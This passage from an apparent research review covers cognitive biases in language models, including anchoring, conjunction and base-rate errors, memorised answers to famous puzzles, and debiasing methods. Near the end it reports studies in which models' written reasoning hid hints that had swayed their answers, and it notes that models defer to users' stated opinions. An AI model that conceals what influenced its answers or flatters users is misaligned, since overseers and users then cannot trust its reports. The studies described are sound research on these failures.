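The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, describes a test closer to Lin and Ng's. The researchers gave each model four labelled examples in the prompt and asked it to classify a new text as positive or negative. They then checked whether it favoured the label more common among the examples. This test is fairer than the one with BERT, because a majority among four examples is very weak evidence about the next text's label. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions relied less on the majority label.

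Zaroukian's experiment with coins and balls used outcomes of known frequency and switched which one was more common, to rule out a preference for a word. Half of the prompts listed the results one by one, and half gave only the totals. The format made no overall difference to predictions of the next ten results, although its effect differed between coins and balls. When asked to predict only the next result, GPT-4o mini nearly always chose the more common outcome, which is the best strategy. But only frequency could make one outcome more memorable than the other, so the experiment could not detect the kind of availability tested with the famous names.

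Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, object that researchers often borrow one particular kind of set-up from psychology, even though the set-up affects how people perform. A model may look more or less human depending on which version of an experiment the researchers copied.

None of these availability scores comes from a current frontier model. Huang and colleagues' 2026 results, described earlier, concern option order in GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. The newest models in Knipper and colleagues' study include o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from the first half of 2025. Since o4-mini already avoided the biased answer 98% of the time, researchers would probably learn little from giving its successors the same questions.

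### Models that have read the experiments

Tversky and Kahneman's participants had never heard of the availability heuristic, but a language model's training data probably includes many descriptions of their experiments. A model may therefore answer correctly that K is more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, without having any general protection against the error. Zaroukian notes that some biases disappeared in later models and suggests that the cause was either better reasoning or human "hard-coding" of the right answers. Textbook accounts in the training data could have the same effect as hard-coding without anyone intending it.

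Knipper and colleagues quote a reply from Gemma 2 9B to a user who had just heard about a plane crash and asked whether to fly. The model said that such stories are "anecdotal evidence" and that flying is statistically very safe. This is correct, but it is also standard advice that appears in a great deal of writing, so the reply does not show how the model would judge a risk that people seldom discuss.

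Researchers can detect a memorised lesson by including questions for which it gives the wrong answer. For example, a model that has only learned to answer "third" will be wrong about the 12 English consonants that are more common in first place. Similarly, a model that has learned that the dramatic cause of death is always the less common one will be wrong about homicide and asthma, because homicide was ten times as common in the figures that Lichtenstein and colleagues used. A model that always picks the dull option will score 100% on a test where that option is always correct, but 50% on a test where the dramatic option is correct in half of the questions.

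Familiarity with the experiments could also make a model look more biased than it is. If a prompt closely resembles a famous experiment, the model may repeat the answer that participants usually gave, because that answer normally follows in its training text.

New scenarios reduce these problems. Malberg and colleagues generated theirs with GPT-4o, so the details were new, but all the tests for a given bias shared the same basic structure. They also published the tests and asked others not to train models on them, but they cannot enforce this. Invented facts that researchers keep private, such as the made-up painters and composers, offer better protection.

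To measure the effect of familiarity, researchers could give a model the original experiment, a reworded version and a new version with invented facts. Lower accuracy on the new version would not show that the model had memorised the original, because the new questions might be harder. It would be better to compare each version with its own control condition and measure how much fame raises the error rate. If fame added one percentage point in the original experiment and 20 in the new version, the model would have learned the right answer to the original problem but would still be open to the bias.

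## Conjunction, base-rate and anchoring errors in language models

If language models judge by availability because they resemble people in general, they should also make other human errors, and in the same direction. Knipper and colleagues found biased answers about three times as often for representativeness as for availability, which counts against a simple version of this idea. Conjunctions, base rates and anchors allow a closer comparison, because researchers have asked people the same or similar questions.

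### Conjunctions and disjunctions

Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, the psychologist Emmanuel Pothos and other researchers asked 1,451 Americans how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win particular states. Each person made 78 judgements. Some were about single results, such as Biden winning Ohio, and others were about combinations, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, or at least one of them.

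Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, put the same questions to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They ran the model 553 times, each time telling it to answer as someone with the age, gender, education and home state of one participant. They let it see only its seven most recent answers, to roughly imitate human working memory.

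The researchers also counted disjunction fallacies, in which "A or B" is judged less probable than A alone or B alone. They called an error double if a conjunction was judged more probable than both of its parts, or a disjunction less probable than both.

| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction judgements with an error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
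| Disjunction judgements with an error | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of those errors that were double | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average distance from 1 of two probabilities that should add up to 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| The same for four probabilities | 1.250 | 0.001 |

The last row covers the four possible combinations of outcomes in two states. People's four probabilities missed the correct total of 1 by 1.25 on average, so they must often have added up to more than 2.

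GPT-5 was far more coherent than people, although the set-up made part of the test easy. The six questions about single results came first, and GPT-5 could see all its earlier answers. Once it had given Biden 32% in Ohio, it only had to subtract that from 100 to get Trump's figure. Li and colleagues asked about a statement and its negation in separate calls and found much larger gaps in Jev and Qwen3.8-27B.

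Many of GPT-5's conjunction errors may also have been trivial, since an excess of one percentage point was enough to count. Its average estimates imply that Biden had about a 9% chance in Missouri and a 32% chance in Ohio. If Biden had won Missouri, he would almost certainly have won Ohio too, so a sensible estimate for winning both is also about 9%. If GPT-5 estimated 9% for Missouri and later, without access to that answer, estimated 10% for both states, that counted as a conjunction error.

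Imannezhad and colleagues think the pattern of errors resembles an early "quantum" model of human judgement. In that model, people consider the more likely event first, which changes how likely the other one seems. The model rules out double errors and links conjunction errors to disjunction errors. The two error rates had a correlation of 0.97 among the 553 runs of GPT-5 and 0.03 among people.

The researchers acknowledge that the correlation could be a side effect of GPT-5's low error rates. Ordinary probability theory could also explain it, through the addition rule:

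P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If GPT-5 gives 9% and 32% to the single results and 10% to both, the addition rule gives 9 + 32 − 10 = 31% for at least one. The 10% is one point above the 9% for the less likely result, and the 31% is one point below the 32% for Ohio, so a single error produces a conjunction fallacy and a disjunction fallacy of the same size. The correlation also combines runs about two sets of states, and the choice of states strongly affected both error rates.

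GPT-5's training data may have included the election result, so the researchers repeated the task for the 2028 election, using 100 of the personas and naming no candidates. The error rates were even lower, at 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions.

Newer models also do well on character sketches like Linda's. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, described Tomasz, a man who hikes every weekend and keeps a notebook of the birds he has seen. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% probability that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Across 20 such sketches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at its high reasoning setting) rated the conjunction below its less likely part on average, even when Jhang asked about each statement in a separate call. Putting the statements in one prompt lowered the conjunction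 by another two to three percentage points relative to the less likely part. People also do better when they see related questions together, as in Kahneman and Tversky's health survey.

### Base rates

*Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, by Beucler, Purcell and colleagues, gives an extreme version of the lawyer-engineer problem. Of 1,000 people at an event, 996 are lawyers and four are engineers. Jack, chosen at random, enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Most people say Jack is more likely to be an engineer. They would be right only if the description were more than 249 times as common among engineers as among lawyers.

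Current models make few errors when a prompt states all the numbers plainly. In one problem Jhang wrote, 1% of cases are real, and a test flags 90% of the real ones and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 cases, the test would flag 9 of the 10 real ones and 99 of the rest, so the probability that a flagged case is real is 9/108, or 8.3%. In a trial run, all the models came so close to the correct answers that Jhang dropped the planned tests for base-rate neglect. Even Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was only slightly off.

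This accuracy may depend on the format. When Jhang put the numbers into short stories, Qwen3-8B's direct answers were off by an average of 30 percentage points and GPT-4o mini's by 11. These averages cover only four problems, and neither model reasoned at length before answering, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models.

Jack's problem is also harder because it omits how common the description is in each profession, so a person or model has to estimate this from what they have learned. Beucler and colleagues asked GPT-4 how well various adjectives fit a typical member of various professions, such as "kind" for nurses. Its ratings predicted people's ratings about as well as the average of four or five human raters did. GPT-4 had therefore learned the stereotypes that mislead people in Jack's problem. However, the researchers prompted it to reproduce human stereotypes, so the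 result does not show that GPT-4 would let them override a base rate.

### Judgements without a formula

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reports that language models' probability estimates for related events often broke the rules of probability in the same ways as people's do. When the researchers asked about the same event repeatedly, the answers varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths suggested that models behave as if they were estimating from a small number of samples, as people do according to one psychological theory. The pattern of variation is weak evidence for this, because answers close to 0% or 100% have little room to vary, whatever produces them.

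The errors Potash found in 2026 models look less human. Incoherence was close to zero when a prompt stated every probability, and largest when models had to judge a claim with several linked parts from verbal descriptions of the sources. On those items, the gap between direct and implied answers averaged 0.64 log-odds for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5, or roughly 15 and 19 percentage points near 50%.

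A claim of this kind is a conjunction, so a model with human-like biases should rate it too high relative to its parts. DeepSeek V4-Pro leaned that way on these items by 0.19 log-odds, but Gemini leaned the other way by 0.32. If language models in general tended to overrate conjunctions, both models should have leaned the same way.

Many everyday judgements have no correct answer to compute. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected 210 of them, such as how likely it is that crops died given a drought. (This is not the Kamath who studied image captions.) Between 25 and 30 people rated each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, for 30 ratings of each item.

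Models and people mostly agreed about what was very likely or very unlikely. They diverged in between because the models rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, although GPT-5 gave them more often than the others. A new group of people gave ratings close to the first group's across the whole scale.

The models' ratings also varied much less than people's. Gemini 3's answers were less spread out than the human ones on all 210 items. The comparison is imperfect because 30 answers from one model are more like one person answering 30 times than 30 people answering once. The lack of middle ratings is the more important finding and may be a sign of overconfidence, but we can't tell whether the models or the people were better calibrated without knowing how often crops die in droughts.

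### Anchoring

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) adapted a well-known anchoring experiment for Jev. In the original, published in 2006, participants rolled two dice and then proposed a prison sentence for a shoplifter. They proposed an average of 5.28 months after a total of 3 and 7.81 months after a total of 9. Jev read a description of a shoplifting case that began with the total of two dice, and assigned a probability to each sentence on a scale from three to nine months. The researchers repeated this 500 times for each total and calculated the average sentence.

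Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months after a dice total of 3 and 6.55 months after a 9. This difference of 0.30 months is in the same direction as the effect in people, but about an eighth of the size. Part of the gap may come from the procedure, since rolling the dice probably holds people's attention on the number better than a written description of a roll would. Jev's average also fell slightly as the total rose from 2 to 4, so its response was not a simple pull towards the number.

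Anchoring can be much stronger in small models. Jhang asked models factual questions after mentioning a number from an unrelated random generator, which was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. Qwen3-8B followed the anchor almost completely. Its estimates were about 2.15 times as high after the high number as after the low one, and the high number was itself 2.25 times the low one. Estimates from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed, but GPT-6.1 Sol had already learned many of the answers, so the test is uninformative for that model.

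This may partly explain why studies of anchoring disagree. Jhang cites two that found less anchoring in models that reason at length, and one that found it persisted in stronger GPT models. The design of the experiment matters as well. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models with a few options for the prompt, the anchor, the question and the treatment of outliers to get 2,430 versions of a single anchoring experiment. A researcher who runs only a few could easily pick atypical ones.

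### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3 made several human-like errors on classic psychology problems, including the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem. The same year, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested GPT models on questions whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, although 10 cents comes to mind first. According to a summary by Imperatrice and colleagues, earlier models made these intuitive errors and ChatGPT made far fewer.

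Since then, models have improved more on some kinds of question than others. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared models from 2023 and 2024 on questions about beliefs, which have a correct answer in probability theory, and questions about preferences. In one preference question, the respondent receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of another $1,000. In a second, the respondent receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both questions, but most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second.

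Newer and larger models gave more correct answers to questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of ten right, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. On questions about preferences, newer and larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 gave one out of six, and Claude 3 Opus gave four. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback moved the models towards human preferences, but they did not test this.

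Bini and colleagues also had a third category for answers that were neither correct nor human-like, which matters because a model can stop making human errors and start making different ones. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found signs of this in seven models released in 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Kraishan took 30 management scenarios from the collection by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases, and measured how far the biasing element moved each model's answer. Scores run from −1 to 1, and are positive when the answer shifts in the human direction and negative when it shifts the other way.

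| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Availability | −0.04 | −0.07 to 0.01 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Confirmation | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Framing | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | −0.91 to 0.03 |

All seven models showed anchoring, but availability bias was close to zero. This difference is hard to explain if models have a single general tendency to reason like people. However, with five scenarios per bias, only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable.

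A negative score for loss aversion may not indicate an error, because, as Kraishan points out, anyone who simply chose the higher average payoff would also score below zero. A framing shift in either direction is inconsistent, because the outcomes are the same under both descriptions. The direction may also depend on the scenario. When Imperatrice and colleagues described outcomes to Jev as losses instead of gains, the probability it gave to the risky option rose by 34 percentage points in the original problem, the same direction as in people, but fell by 11 points in an edited version.

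Kraishan mainly wanted to find out whether longer reasoning reduces bias. Many psychologists attribute errors like these to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower thinking can correct. If a model's written reasoning works like slow thinking, more of it should reduce bias. Kraishan compared models with and without reasoning and recorded how many tokens each used, because the token limits set in the requests often had little effect. GPT-5.1, for example, used about 117 tokens on average whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192.

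Reasoning did not reduce the bias. The average size of the shifts was 0.03 larger with reasoning than without it, which is within the range of chance. No model's bias fell reliably as it used more tokens. However, the test did not cover very long reasoning, since the average length for each question stayed below about 3,400 tokens.

Two other studies also found no clear benefit from more reasoning. Kamath and colleagues compared low and high reasoning settings on 30 of their items and found no significant change in the typical rating for any item or model. In Potash's study, the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent models used 4,400 to 7,200. When the same model reasoned for longer about a reworded question, its answers were no more coherent.

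By contrast, *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) found less anchoring in a reasoning model during simulated price negotiations. Reasoning may help mainly when there is a procedure to follow. A model that writes out the base-rate calculation will get 8.3%, but no calculation gives the right sentence for shoplifting. A model can therefore reason at length about the sentence and still start from the anchor and stay near it.

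### Correct answers that depend on familiar wording

Jev's results on conjunctions show that a classic problem can be a misleading test. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original wording but wrongly in all 500 responses to an edited version, where its average confidence was about 95%.

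The 500 repetitions show only that Jev answers the same prompt consistently, so the researchers wrote 30 more scenarios. Jev was wrong in 54% of responses. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine, and on two others it went from always wrong to always right when the order of the options changed. Jev also solved adapted versions of three trick questions every time, so new wording does not always cause errors. It is a fast, specialised model, so these results do not apply directly to models that reason before answering.

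General-purpose models also lose accuracy when researchers change a famous problem's surface details but keep its structure. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on most of the classic probability paradoxes tested, and an average drop of more than 20% on the altered versions.

Researchers can also change a problem's correct answer while keeping the problem superficially the same. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching doubles the chance of winning, although most people prefer to stay. When the same study altered the problem so that staying was correct, several models still recommended switching, whereas someone new to the puzzle who followed the usual intuition would have answered correctly.

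*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same kind of error using 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed a few words in famous puzzles to make them trivial, then retold the trivial versions as different stories as a control. All the models did better on the new stories, so they could solve the problems, but the familiar wording had misled them.

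A question's familiar style can be enough to trigger a shortcut. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions that looked like riddles but had plain, literal answers. The models answered about half of them as if there were a trick, compared with 83% of real riddles.

The errors in this section closest to availability are those in which a well-known solution comes readily and displaces the right one. GPT-4 did something similar when decoding a cipher, replacing an improbable sentence with a more common one. The same process can lead a model to answer the original Linda problem correctly but a changed version incorrectly.

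### Similar errors with different causes

People and models can make the same error for different reasons. People may choose the feminist bank teller because they judge by resemblance, or because they take "probable" to mean "plausible". Zaroukian notes that a model could have learned this reading of "probable" from its training text. GPT-5's small errors about the election may instead come from failing to account for an earlier answer, not from judging by resemblance.

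Researchers have begun to study the internal mechanisms of anchoring in language models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models can resist an anchor when they are confident and are swayed by it when they are not, whether or not their answers are accurate. This suggests that an anchor influences the choice between candidate answers when the model doesn't clearly favor one. Tversky and Kahneman, by contrast, attributed anchoring in people to adjusting too little from the anchor.

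People who are prone to one of these errors are not necessarily prone to the others either. In the election study, how often a person made conjunction errors was almost unrelated to how often they made disjunction errors. The results so far suggest that availability in language models is a separate effect, or several, and that finding anchoring in a model is no reason to expect availability effects.

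Evidence for a shared mechanism would be stronger if people's and models' answers changed in the same way as a problem was varied. The lawyer and engineer problem suits this test because Beucler and colleagues have published more than 100,000 short versions of it, with a rating for the strength of each stereotype. For example, if "kind" describes 90% of nurses and 30% of politicians, a kind person from a mixed group of the two is more likely to be a nurse only when nurses make up over a quarter of the group. Researchers could vary the share of nurses and record where people and models switch from one answer to the other. A model that switches at 25% is combining the stereotype and the share of nurses correctly, while one that still answers "nurse" at 1% is relying on the stereotype. If people and a model switched at the same wrong points across hundreds of such items, a shared process would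 be more plausible, although the model might still have learned the pattern from people's writing.

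## Reducing the errors and deciding when to rely on a machine's estimate

A model that avoids an error only because it recognises a famous problem may still make it on a new one. A more general remedy must change how the model reaches its estimate. Researchers have tried changing the words in the prompt, the activity inside the network, the form of the answer and the source of the evidence.

### Masking loaded words

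In *Meaningless is better*, Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024) substituted meaningless codes for words that might trigger a bias. This removes the words' associations but keeps the question's structure. They tested this with 680 prompts, mostly on a conjunction problem and a counting task.

The conjunction problem described a woman with long hair and a colourful coat, reading in a café. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2 had to choose whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. In 80 attempts, they never chose "an artist", the correct answer, although Gemini declined to answer in 19 of them. When codes replaced words such as "artist" and "reading", the models were right in 14 of 40 attempts. When each code also came with a neutral description, they were right in 13 of 40.

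This is an improvement, but random guessing would be right about 20 times in 40. The effect varied between models. GPT-4 was right all ten times with the descriptions and once without them, while Gemini was never right with them and right all ten times without. Although masking had removed the stereotype, one of Gemini's explanations still made the conjunction error by treating the option with the extra code as more likely because the code suggested a more specific detail.

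The counting task is closer to availability. Models read a small table of animals and their traits, and listed every combination of traits that at least two animals shared. Llama 3.1 405B found 194 of 235 combinations when the table used ordinary words and 230 when it used codes, though with codes it also listed more combinations that were not in the table. Chadimová and colleagues suggest that the codes kept the model's knowledge of animals from interfering. However, Llama found 201 combinations in a table of false facts, such as six-legged rabbits. If knowledge of real animals had caused the errors, Llama should have made more of them with the false table than with the true one.

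Masking can help only when the prompt contains all the evidence. It could remove the effect of fame from a list of painters and composers, but a question comparing homicide and diabetes would be impossible to answer with those two words masked.

### Changing the network's activity

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce bias inside the model. Their benchmark, CogBias, presents each item with and without the part meant to cause the bias and measures the difference. To find a matching pattern in the network, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged relying on a heuristic. They recorded the network's activity for each prompt and averaged the differences to get a direction, v. While the model was answering, they subtracted some of that direction from its activity, h:

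h′ = h − αv

The parameter α sets the strength of the change. At the best settings found, the change cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% in Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5.

The direction v probably does not represent bias specifically. Random directions also reduced the number of biased answers, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Directions learned for one family of biases worked almost as well on the others. Perhaps any sufficiently strong disturbance makes a model less likely to give its usual answer. Adjusting Qwen2.5 to reduce its judgement biases also lowered its average score on 25 tests of other abilities by 19 points, although Llama's score barely changed.

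Huang and colleagues also tried instructing models to avoid bias. The instruction greatly reduced the preference for the first option in a list but made judgement biases slightly worse. Warnings did not help Lichtenstein's participants either.

CogBias does not test availability. One set of prompts told the models that vivid events are easier to recall, but the researchers measured whether the order of two options affected the models' choice. Their method also requires access to the network's internal activity, which users of most commercial models do not have.

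### Asking for several estimates

A user can average several estimates instead of relying on one. Jhang tested this on four models, most of them fairly small. Some problems required combining a base rate with a test result. Others gave the success rates of two groups, or the equivalent failure rates, and asked for the overall chance of success. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

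| What the prompt requested | Base-rate problems | Success or failure problems |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with a weight for each | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for several estimates nearly eliminated the errors on one kind of problem and increased them on the other. The request for weights had changed the estimates themselves. When Jhang averaged the same answers with equal weights instead, the errors changed by less than 0.1 points, so the averaging formula did not cause the increase.

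Results on anchoring were just as uneven. On a scale where 1 means following an irrelevant number completely, asking for several estimates reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. The estimates in these tests were not independent, because the model wrote all five in one response, with the earlier ones in its context. When a problem has a formula, asking the model to do the arithmetic is a better choice than asking for several estimates.

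### Why averaging leaves a shared bias

Averaging cancels random errors, as in the earlier example of guesses about diabetes deaths, but leaves any bias that the estimates share. Suppose the true figure is 10% and a model's estimates scatter around 20%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) after averaging for this case and for two cases with no bias.

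| Estimates averaged | Bias of 10 points, independent random errors | No bias, independent errors | No bias, errors correlated at 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.6 | 5.3 |

If the estimates share a bias, averaging a hundred of them is hardly better than using one. The average may even be more misleading, because it will be very close to 20% every time and so look reliable.

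The last column shows that averaging also helps little when estimates tend to be wrong by similar amounts on the same questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. Asking a model from another company therefore adds less independent information than one might expect.

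### Retrieving statistics and calculating with them

The most direct remedy for availability is to replace recall with a count. A model with a search tool can look up the number of deaths from homicide and diabetes, so its estimate no longer depends on how often newspapers mention either. The search has to find death statistics, though, because ten news stories about homicide would reintroduce the bias from news coverage.

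Many questions also require a calculation. *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for medical diagnosis in which the language model does none of the probabilistic reasoning. The model talks to the patient and converts each reply into a finding with a confidence label, such as "fever, likely". A separate program has a table of how common each disease is and how often each finding occurs with it. The program uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each disease, and picks the next question by how informative the answer is expected to be. It gives a diagnosis once the probability of a disease passes a set threshold, and withholds one if none does.

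This system, with the small model GPT-5.4 nano handling the conversation, correctly diagnosed 78% of 50 simulated patients, compared with 60% for the much larger GPT-5.4 on its own. Part of the advantage came from the program's table, which was based on about a million records from the same synthetic collection as the test patients. Kesmen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with tables written by the language models. The small model with the program then only matched the larger model's accuracy on the cases each chose to diagnose, at about a tenth of the cost per token. But the larger model on its own did much worse on rare diseases, as one would expect if it produces common diagnoses more readily.

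The program cannot correct evidence that the language model has misread. When Kesmen and colleagues paired it with six small models, accuracy on the same 50 patients ranged from 56% to 78%. The program also cannot diagnose a disease that is missing from its table, and the base rates in the table have to match the clinic's patients. Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of patients with disease A and 30% of those with disease B, and every patient has one or the other. If 5% of patients have A, someone with the symptom has a 14% chance of having it. In a specialist clinic where half of the patients have A, the chance is 75%.

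*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) includes a case that an evaluator labelled as availability bias. The patient had violet patches of skin, low blood counts and a list of medicines that suggested an earlier blood disease. The model Kimi K2 Thinking concentrated on infections and a skin cancer called Kaposi sarcoma, but the patient's lymphoma had returned. It is unclear from the transcript whether the model chose those diagnoses because they came readily or because it failed to connect the clues. Accurate base rates alone would not have prevented the mistake, since the model also had to recognise the medicines as evidence.

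### What confidence and written reasoning leave out

People often use a model's stated confidence to decide whether to check an answer. But that confidence, like the confidence value in NARS, usually reflects how much evidence supports the answer, not how that evidence was selected.

Suppose a model searches for a drug's side effects and finds 20 case reports, 18 of which describe liver damage. If it treats them as a random sample of patients, it will estimate the risk at 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. But doctors write case reports mainly when something unusual happens, so the true risk could be 1%. Finding 180 such reports out of 200 would make the model more confident in the wrong answer, because the interval would narrow to between 85% and 93%.

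A model's written reasoning may not reveal such problems, because it can omit what affected the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer and comparing the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning does not mention the hint, the reasoning is incomplete. *Lie to Me* (2026), for example, used six kinds of hint, including a claim that a Stanford professor favours an answer and a supposed answer key hidden in the question's metadata.

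*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early experiment in which researchers reordered answer options to favour one of them. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers without ever mentioning the order. Models trained to reason at length are better at disclosing such influences but still unreliable. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 study by Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention hints that had influenced them, acknowledging some kinds only 25% of the time.

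In these tests, the hint was in the prompt, so the model could have mentioned it. An influence from training data is harder to report, because a model has no record of which documents shaped its estimate. It may write that homicide is common "based on crime statistics" when news stories had more influence on the number. Written reasoning is still useful because a reader can check its arithmetic and sources without knowing how the model arrived at them.

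### When the user's prompt contains the bias

The user may introduce the bias by mentioning a recent news story or giving an opinion along with the question. Sun and Kok (2024) measured the effect on accuracy in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*. They asked models whether sentences about sport were plausible, then added a remark from the user to the end of each prompt. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

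| Remark added to the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user thinks the statement is wrong | 0.3 | 6.0 | 24.2 | 7.1 |
| The user thinks the statement is true | 2.7 | 2.3 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| The user read it in a recent news article | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 10.1 |

Mistral's largest drop was from 75% to 51%, about what it would have scored by guessing. GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, was affected least. All four are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

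Sun and Kok classify all three remarks as availability bias, but the first two state an opinion. A model that changes its answer in response may be agreeing with the user, which is a different fault. Only the third remark, the news article, resembles availability, and the article would be some evidence if it were real. In all three cases, a user who reveals the answer they expect can no longer treat the model's agreement as independent support.

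### Whether people and models err on the same cases

A reviewer is less useful if they make the same mistakes as the model. Suppose 100 of a model's estimates are wrong. A reviewer who notices 80% of the errors will let 20 through. But if half of the errors come from a shortcut that the reviewer shares, and the reviewer misses all of those and 20% of the rest, 60 will get through.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, found that people and models make similar kinds of error on abstract puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The researchers took a program that implements the correct rule and searched for small changes that would make it produce a particular wrong answer. They found such changes for about half of the wrong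 answers from both people and models.

The altered programs suggest that both groups often used rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples. Among the human errors that the programs reproduced, about a fifth came from a rule that fitted some examples but not all. In one set of puzzles, 41% of those partial rules fitted only the first example or first few. But a person and a model can both oversimplify and still fail on different puzzles, so these results do not show how often a person would miss a model's error.

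Spiro found that, on questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters and models largely overestimated or underestimated the chance of "yes" on the same topics. The correlation was 0.87, but it rests on only five topics and is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). For later questions the correlation was −0.28, based on just 60 questions. Surprising outcomes could also create a resemblance, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction.

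The evidence that models share errors with each other is stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This agreement was substantially higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer. A second model from the same developer is therefore likely to be a particularly weak check on the first.

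### Forecasting as a test of reliance

Forecasting shows how much these issues matter in practice, because every forecast eventually has a known outcome. On the forecasting website Metaculus, teams of AI systems compete against professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score relative to the professionals, where zero means they did equally well.

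| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports a similar result from July, when the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. The best individuals are still ahead, since four of the ten professionals on Metaculus beat every AI system last summer.

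The choice of forecasts to combine makes a large difference. The summer team consisted of the ten best AI systems. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, about as badly as the AI teams of 2024. Adding more forecasters doesn't help if most of them are worse or repeat the same mistakes.

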